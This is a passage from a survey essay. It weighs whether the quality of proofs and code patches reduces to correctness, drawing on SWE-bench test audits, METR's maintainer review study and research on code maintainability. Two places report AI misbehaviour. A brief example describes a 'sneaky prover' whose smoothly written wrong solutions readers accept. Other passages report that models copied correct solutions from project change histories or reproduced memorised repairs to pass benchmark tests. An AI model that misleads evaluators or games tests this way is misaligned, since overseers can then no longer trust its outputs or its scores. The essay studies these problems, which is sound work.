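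Some researchers now treat clarity as a separate stage of the work. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for a classic problem about networks. The main ideas came entirely from an AI model. In a description quoted by Aaronson, the researchers say that they verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. If only correctness mattered, they could have stopped after verifying it.

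### How mathematicians describe proofs

These reactions come from a few bloggers. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein studied the matter more systematically in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015). They asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. They then looked for adjectives that tended to go together, and found that the ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, although mathematicians often mention them together.

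A single score for four largely separate dimensions requires a rule for combining them. A proof might be precise and useful but ugly, or beautiful but useless. Lean's check comes closest to measuring precision, but even there it is coarser than the mathematicians' ratings.

Each mathematician in that survey had a different proof in mind, so the survey couldn't show whether they would agree about the same one. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein therefore asked a group of mathematicians to rate a single proof. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions, including precision, which might seem the least personal.

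Some of this disagreement may come from the rating scale, since one person's "very accurate" can be another's "fairly accurate". Comparisons avoid that problem. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2024), Sa, Alcock and colleagues asked British and Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates to compare pieces of mathematics in pairs, the same kind of judgment that reward models learn from. They found agreement about beauty within and between the groups. The agreement could reflect a shared taste, but it shows that mathematicians' appraisals are less idiosyncratic than the 2016 survey suggests.

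William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He thought the 1976 computer proof of the four-color theorem was controversial because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it.

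Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers assumed a lot of background that few readers shared, and within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it. The theorems were correct, but he came to think that he had given people answers when they wanted understanding. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought.

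Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres and later led a project to check that proof by computer, has different priorities from Thurston. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. By that standard, 17 million lines that pass every check are a major success, despite the minor fault of lacking a readable paper.

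### An effect on readers or a preference

On one view, a proof's clarity is an effect on its readers, and so a matter of fact. Kirchner and colleagues measured one such effect by timing their contractors and counting their mistakes. Thurston's standard is broader but also concerns what a proof does for its readers. If clarity is such an effect, a rater who calls a proof clear can be wrong, because they may have learned less from it than they think.

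There are signs that the proofs readers prefer are not always the ones that help them most. Fortnow reports a remark by the computer scientist Noam Nisan that a badly written proof can lead to better understanding, because the reader has to work out the details. If Nisan is right, some readers would choose a tidy proof but learn more from a messy one. A reward model trained on their choices would correctly predict which proof they prefer, but not which one teaches them more. The sneaky prover is a more troubling example. Suppose that half of a set of solutions are wrong, but all are written so smoothly that readers accept every one. The readers may well describe them all as clear, even though only 50% of their verdicts are right.

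A test of clarity has to measure the relevant effect on readers, however. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people can tell right solutions from wrong ones, but once Lean has certified a proof, nobody needs to read it to find out whether it is correct. Fortnow's experience with Håstad's manuscript shows that someone can check a proof without getting much else from it. A better test for the two VP ≠ VNP papers would be to give each to a group of graduate students and ask them to explain the main idea, say where the argument would fail for the determinant, or prove a related bound. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that mathematicians could learn from research on how people understand software, including his own doctoral work in the 1980s, for which he analyzed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained code.

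Clarity can depend on the reader and still be a matter of fact, as with redundant steps. Thurston observed that two specialists can explain to each other in minutes what an outsider would need days to get from a paper. The other view is that clarity is a preference that varies with the reader, and the disagreement in the 2016 survey and the contrast between Hales and Thurston support it.

The harder problem is how to combine the effects on different readers. Suppose that 90% of specialists and 50% of students can answer questions about proof A after reading it, and that the figures for proof B are 80% and 70%. If specialists are a share $w$ of the readers, A does better overall when

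$$90w + 50(1-w) > 80w + 70(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is above two thirds. All four percentages are facts about the proofs and their readers. The value of $w$ is a fact too if the proof has a known audience, but for a new theorem, somebody has to decide whom it should serve. The choice of test matters in the same way, because a proof that makes the main idea obvious may be a poor guide for anyone who wants to extend it.

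The measurable view is therefore the stronger one for a given reader and purpose, but people's preferences determine which readers and purposes they choose. Mathematicians may soon spend more time on such choices. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges them to ask what they want to happen to mathematics as well as what will happen to it.

The completeness claim doesn't support the quality reading on either view of clarity. If clarity affects readers in a way that makes one correct proof better than another, checking correctness doesn't give the whole ranking. If clarity is only a preference, all correct proofs of a theorem could be equally good, as the completeness claim requires. But then a reward model that scores a clear solution above a muddled one can only be estimating what people like, which is the preference reading.

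## Unit tests as specifications: the SWE-bench audits

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but programmers rarely write one for a program. They write unit tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs. SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, relies on these tests. In 2026, engineers reviewing the tests for OpenAI found many that reject correct repairs.

### From a repaired bug to a task

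*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The researchers kept accepted changes that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and added or edited tests. They ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

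For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code. It never sees the tests, which come in two kinds:

- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own repair is in place
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after that repair and show whether a patch has broken something else

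A SWE-bench patch has to pass all of its task's tests. A typical task has about 51 tests that check whether existing functionality still works, and a patch that fails just one gets the same 0 as an empty patch. Two patches that pass every test get the same score, even if the maintainers would accept only one of them.

Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the original repair. But the fail-to-pass tests come from the same pull request as that repair, and developers usually write such tests to confirm that their own change works.

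In one task, the issue came from a scikit-learn user who noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and who asked whether they were missing something. A developer could make the setting work, explain in the documentation that it does nothing, or remove it. The maintainers discussed this on the pull request and decided to phase the setting out. The test therefore requires a warning in the maintainers' exact words, including two version numbers of the library, which nobody could work out from the issue.

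### The Verified subset

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses the scikit-learn task to explain why the benchmark needed cleaning. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the description left open and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3.

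The developers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark. GPT-4o's best result was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but results also improved on tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible.

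### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. In the audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

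| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require details missing from the description | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests cover functions missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct repairs cause such failures, so flawed tasks would be unusually common in that group. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

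The task pylint-4551 shows the most common flaw. Pylint checks Python code, and part of it draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams didn't reflect type hints, which are notes in the code that mark a variable `a` as text, for instance. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it. If a model gives its function another name, or puts the new code inside an existing function, the import fails and none of the file's tests run, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

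The issue is also an imprecise specification. The user hoped to see `a : String` in the diagram, but the type hint in their code was `str`, so a developer would have to decide which to print.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover too much. SymPy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. A user had tried $a = 17^2 = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Since 17 divides 289, $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function didn't return it. The task describes only this bug. The pull request behind it, however, resolved three issues at once, and also made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often repaired the bug they had been told about and then failed the tests for the other two.

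Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original repairs from memory. A pass on such tasks may show only that the model has memorized what the maintainers did. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

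### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had built SWE-Bench Pro with such flaws in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how people wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on the tests used to grade it. If the tests called a new function or class, the description gave its name, which would have prevented the pylint problem. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public.

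On the public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

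It sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which require details that the description leaves open
- underspecified descriptions, which omit something that the tests check and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which an incomplete repair can pass
- misleading descriptions, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the Open Library project. The description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

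In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the kinds of flaw the agents had identified. The engineers were stricter and more often found several flaws in one task. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter had picked out, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

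If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are due to low-coverage tests, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from the project's change history.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, five months after making it.

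### Loosening the tests

These audits relied on experts, who are expensive and can review only a limited number of tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to check every task in both benchmarks for overly strict tests. The models received each task's description and tests, but not the original fix. They flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public part of Pro. Among tasks that human reviewers had already judged, they caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

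In one flagged task, from Django, a form for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The goal stated in the issue was to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the strict tests in the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29% then passed, mostly in five tasks where the patches seemed incomplete. When the model was allowed to leave those tests unchanged, it changed none of them.

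If every rescued patch counted as a success, 28 of the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard would change rank. That is an upper limit, because some of the loosened tests are now too weak. Another concern is that the model that loosened the tests had been one of the judges. Still, the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the original tests rejected many correct repairs.

### Possible replacements

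OpenAI named no successor to SWE-Bench Pro, and no single benchmark has replaced it. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already switched to DeepSWE in its index of coding ability in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the switch raised the score of one of OpenAI's systems from 65 to 76, past a competitor at 73, though the system hadn't changed. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the index, with 70 points to GPT-6 Astra's 67. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline results. The research group Epoch AI combines several benchmarks into one software-engineering score. Fable 5.1 leads on that score by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

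Some newer benchmarks try to avoid fixed tests taken from old pull requests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses an AI agent that follows experts' recipes to write tests suited to each submitted solution. Meta released another, ProgramBench, in May 2026. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes it, a model gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The running program is most of the specification, so if it has a bug that the tests happen to cover, a correct copy has to reproduce the bug.

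DeepSWE's builders wrote its 113 tasks and their tests from scratch, but this doesn't seem to have stopped the tests from accepting bad patches. In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent examined patches that had passed their benchmarks' tests and wrote further tests for requirements in the task description. It kept only the tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent removed any that went beyond the description. Of the passing patches, 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE failed at least one of the remaining new tests.

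In one DeepSWE task, the official tests checked the size of a compressed file but didn't try to open it. One patch cut off the end of the file when it was too large. The patch passed, but the shortened file was no longer valid.

### Correct relative to a specification

All these audits compare the tests with some other account of what the program should do. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) explains why people can't avoid such comparisons. It describes an American warning station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in 1960. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. Smith argues that proving the program correct would probably not have helped, because designers who hadn't thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too.

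In computer science, a proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith points out that this only shows that the specification, which describes the result, agrees with the program, which describes the steps for producing it. When they disagree, the specification is no more trustworthy than the program, since people write both and make mistakes in both. He wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

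His example is a program that splits a number $C$ into two factors. The specification is

$$A \times B = C.$$

Suppose a program is specified to return two integers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but its author wanted 2 and 7. The author adds that neither factor may be 1, and a new version of the program returns −1 and −14, which meets the revised specification too.

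Smith also imagines a refrigerator contract that says only that the inside must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag might qualify, yet a good refrigerator would break the contract if the customer put a running toaster inside it. A specification can therefore be too loose and too strict at the same time.

Unit tests are even weaker than the specifications Smith had in mind. If the only test for the factoring program is that 14 must give 2 and 7, in that order, a program that returns 7 and 2 fails, while one that returns 2 and 7 for every number passes. The test wrongly rejects the first program, as in the pylint problem, and wrongly accepts the second, as in the case of the damaged compressed file.

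A change in OpenAI's vocabulary also fits Smith's claim that you can't tell from a disagreement which side is wrong. In February, OpenAI said that tasks like the SymPy one had "wide tests", which locates the fault in the tests. In July, it called the same category "underspecified prompts", which locates the fault in the description, although the mismatch between the two is the same.

The benchmark's builders could repair the Django form task by loosening the test or by adding to the description that the form must return "0-0-0". The same patch, which returns what the user typed, would be correct after the first change but incorrect after the second. Deng and colleagues mostly took the second approach, writing requirements to match the tests. A later project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 of the public tasks. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it revised 75 of these because their tests were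 too narrow.

### The standard behind a test

If correctness is only agreement with a specification, it is hard to see how a test could be wrong. An engineer who calls the pylint test wrong must be comparing it with something else. Smith does the same when he treats 1 and 14 as a mistake, since those numbers satisfy the written specification. Someone who holds the quality reading can conclude that the tests are meant to match a further standard, and that the audits found places where they don't.

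This is a good objection to treating the tests as the final standard. But the tests are themselves judged against another specification, usually an informal one. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct repair by competent developers who know the project and have read the description would pass the tests. The answer depends on what such developers would assume, and the reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro didn't always agree about that.

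Yao and colleagues say that their second agent treats the description as the sole authority. Their method also relies on an assumption about every task, which they write as

$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(T)$ is the behaviour that the tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ the behaviour that the description requires, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ the behaviour of the reference solution. Overly strict tests break the first part of this chain. The Open Library task also breaks the second part, because the description requires one space and the official test requires two. In a conflict like this, the reference solution takes precedence over the description. If the agent wrote a test for one space, the reference solution would fail it and the agent would discard the test.

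The SymPy tests show that a test can suit one task and be unfair for another. SymPy's developers made no mistake, since the tests suited a pull request meant to resolve three issues. The tests became unfair only when SWE-bench paired them with the description of just one of those issues.

Smith considers looking beyond the description to what people intended, and asks "whose intent matters?" In the scikit-learn case, the user may have wanted `copy` to work, whereas the maintainers wanted to remove it. Neither was wrong about any fact. The maintainers had the authority to decide which repair the library needed, and their decision created that part of the standard. Until they decided, there was probably no right answer.

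Other parts don't depend on anyone's decision. Zero solves the user's equation in the SymPy issue, so a function meant to return all the solutions is faulty if it leaves out zero. A compressed file that nobody can open is useless to anyone who wants the contents. A reviewer who says that the pylint issue mentions `get_annotation` has misread it. The existence claim therefore holds for programs in a qualified form. Once people have settled what a program is for, whether it does that is a fact, and some patches are bad for any purpose anyone has proposed.

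A reward score trained on the original pylint tests would favour patches that name their new function `get_annotation`. The name doesn't make the code better, and raters comparing the diagrams would have no reason to prefer those patches. The score would measure how closely a patch resembles the one the maintainers happened to write, rather than its quality or what raters prefer.

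## Code that passes its tests and is still refused: METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often project maintainers would reject AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers of three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches to their own software and rejected more than half of those that had passed.

### How the maintainers reviewed

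METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. The main analysis used only the reviews of these 265 and counted every patch that failed the tests as refused.

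The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. In ordinary reviews, the author's identity can matter a good deal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's history with a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. Some refusals also have little to do with the code. Of the 306 rejected AI-written fixes examined in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3% had been inactive for a long time.

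In METR's study, maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, and asked them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which favored the models.

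METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers refuse a third of the patches that were good enough for their projects, a raw merge rate makes the models look worse than they are. METR therefore divided each merge rate by 68%. Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, 60 of its patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 34. The adjusted merge rate is

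$$\frac{34\%}{0.68} = 50\%,$$

and the gap to the test pass rate shrinks from 26 points to 10. The test pass rate needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. If $T$ is the average test pass rate and $M$ the raw merge rate, then

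$$T - M = 34.9, \qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives a $T$ of about 58% and an $M$ of about 23%. The maintainers therefore refused about 61% of the passing patches, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half would not be merged, even after adjusting.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers accept only patches that are good enough. If they also accept 10% of the patches that fall short, the share of passing patches that are good enough drops from 58% to about 51%, close to METR's summary. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted refusal rate between about 27% and 51%.

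The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since one person reviewed all the pytest patches, it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's own.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores across successive models, but calls this evidence weak. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

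### Bugs and bad code

The reasons for refusal matter more to the completeness claim than the overall rate. The maintainers chose among three:

- core functionality, when the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs
- breaking other code, when it damages something elsewhere in the project
- code quality, when it is verbose, for instance, or ignores the project's standards

Some patches were refused because they failed at their core function or broke other code, which are errors that the tests missed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that basic functional errors made up a meaningful part of the refusals. These refusals don't contradict the completeness claim, because better tests would have caught the errors and correctness could still be the whole of quality. It would therefore be a mistake to cite METR's "roughly half" as the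 share of working patches that maintainers find badly written.

Only the refusals for code quality count against the claim, because in those cases the maintainer's main objection is to something other than whether the patch works. These refusals were common enough to change how the models compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the merge rate hardly rose, because patches that would once have failed the tests now failed review for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 issues, barely more than Opus 4, and improved mainly in the quality of its code. A reward based on the tests would therefore rise from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, even though the merge rate hardly changed, and would miss most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

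*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example of working code that a maintainer would refuse. The task, from a C++ project, was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the program. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the error stream.

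Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish them. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of Claude's warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. How easily code can be changed without causing such errors is a large part of what programmers mean by maintainability.

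### One issue in 27

METR assumed that a patch that fails the tests would also fail review. The maintainers checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, or 3.7%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

But OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's figure is based on one case in 27, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 19%, which includes 16%. METR also took its failed patches from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random.

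The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch. At a rate of 16%, about four of the 27 issues would have flawed tests. If the failed patches for those four issues were as good as the patches that passed elsewhere, the maintainers would have accepted one or two of them, since they accepted about 39% of passing patches. But flawed tasks should be more common than 16% among failures, so METR's single case is still on the low side.

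If the tests reject more valid work than METR found, the true gap between tests and maintainers is somewhat smaller than 24.2 points. Correcting for the 3.7% made little difference.

### Human patches that the projects had merged

The maintainers refused about 15 of the 47 human patches. Some of these refusals may be due to standards that had tightened since the original merge, or to the missing automatic checks. But on average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable. They rated about 85% of the patches at least 80% of the way there, so at least half of the refused patches met that threshold. METR concludes that the last stretch before a merge is partly subjective.

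The 68% figure doesn't show that there is no single ranking of patches by quality. Two maintainers could rank every patch in the same order and still disagree on about a third of the merge decisions, because one requires higher quality before merging. Their rankings could also differ, for example if one cares most about short code and the other about careful error handling.

METR's data can't separate these possibilities, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Even the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them. Having several maintainers each compare the same pairs of patches would remove differences in strictness and show whether they agree on the ranking.

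Older research suggests that a single verdict depends partly on who reviews the code. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) studied two large software communities, OpenStack and Qt, where reviewers sometimes give the same patch both positive and negative scores. In 70% of the patches with such a split, the positive scores came first, so ending those reviews early would have missed the objections.

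When training a reward model, how strict a maintainer is matters less than how they rank patches. A reward model trained on yes-or-no verdicts that don't identify the maintainer would mix strictness with ranking. It might give pytest patches low scores only because the pytest maintainer refuses more often.

### Models from 2026

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The closest repeat with current models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria for merging a solution. Maintainers label a criterion a blocker if they would refuse any patch that failed it. A patch that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the points.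 The multi-line warning was a blocker, so Claude's working patch would have scored 0.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. A patch with no blocking faults can still lose points for style, so these scores are not merge rates. They do show that current models still often fall short of what maintainers ask for. Because the tasks are much harder than METR's, the scores can't be used to tell whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed since 2025.

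In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because close review repeatedly found faults in the merged code. This fits METR's 68% figure, since maintainers merge changes they or their colleagues would fault on a second look.

In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) judged quality with software tools instead of maintainers. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on a smaller version of SWE-bench. The newer models resolved more issues. But on the issues both models in a pair resolved (71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek), the newer model's patches scored no better on security, maintainability or speed, and used slightly more memory.

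METR's maintainers, by contrast, saw code quality improve from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The studies compared different models and measured different things. On one of the two code checkers, most of the paired differences were exactly zero. A tool that looks for known kinds of bad code may give two patches the same result even when a maintainer would clearly prefer one of them.

### Good for what?

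A defender of the preference reading could say that "code quality" just means code written the way maintainers like it. Some evidence supports this. Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021), in *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, compared 27,736 OpenStack patches before and after review and found that review made them more like patches the project had already accepted. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), reviewers choosing between patches rated readability as the biggest influence on their decisions, and readability depends on what a reader is used to.

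The philosopher Peter Geach offers a way to resist this conclusion in *Good and Evil* (1956). He noticed that "good" doesn't work like "red". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you can conclude that it is a red car. You can't work out that something is a good car this way, because you have to know what kind of thing it is before you can judge whether it is good.

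Geach thought that once we know what kind of thing something is, whether it is a good one doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Someone who understands cricket but doesn't care for it can still say what makes a wicket good for batting. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for can't say what makes a good one until they learn that hygrometers measure humidity.

The same code can thus be a good script for a single afternoon and a bad patch to scikit-learn, which volunteers will have to change for years. If part of a library patch's purpose is to be easy to change, then its maintainability is a fact about the patch, just as accuracy is a fact about a hygrometer. On this view, the multi-line warning is a fault whether or not the maintainer minds it.

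House style is harder to classify, because the choice of convention is arbitrary but breaking it may cause real problems. The name `get_annotation` is no better in itself than `getAnnotation`, but in a library that names hundreds of functions the first way, a function named the second way is harder to guess and to find. A maintainer who objects to a harmless departure from the convention is expressing a preference, but an objection that the departure will slow down the next programmer is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

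Geach's argument also makes it harder to claim that reward scores measure quality. He held that "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard, so he would have said that it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. "Response" seems nearly as empty. A reward model that scores proofs, patches and poems on one scale could still be measuring quality, but it would have to apply a different standard to each kind. Geach compares "good" to "square of": every number has a definite square, but no single multiplier turns every number into its square. Even if a reward model applies the right standard to patches, that doesn't show that it applies the right one to poems.

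His argument also leaves open who decides what kind of thing is being judged. "Patch" could mean a change that closes an issue today or one that people can build on for ten years. Maintainers usually decide which they want, and the tests can't determine that choice.

### Does bad code cost more later?

If maintainability is a matter of fact, it should affect what happens to the code later, and the software industry has long believed that it does. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 commercial codebases, found up to 15 times more defects in the lowest-quality code than in healthy code, and changes to the lowest-quality code took more than twice as long. However, difficult parts of a program may be both messier and more prone to bugs, so the low quality may not be the cause.

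Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a more controlled test. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions that each task's issue concerned. An AI agent rewrote them, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the tests of existing behavior. Then an agent tried to resolve the issue, once starting from the human code and once from the AI-written code. The agents did worse on AI-written code in 12 of the 16 pairings of four models with four benchmarks, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

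Both starting points had passed the same tests, but one was usually easier to build on. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the difference. Subtler changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted it better, which may be why the tools in Sun and colleagues' study found so little.

Memorization is another possible explanation. The human code is the real code from GitHub, and the original repairs fit that version. Leading models have memorized some of these repairs, and a model that has partly memorized one would have an advantage on the human code that has nothing to do with maintainability.

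Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, avoided part of this problem by using three private codebases along with three public ones. They work at SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality. They had AI agents make a messier copy of each clean codebase and a cleaner copy of each messy one, without changing what the programs did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks on both versions, ten times each. It solved about as many tasks on the messy code as on the clean code, but on the clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

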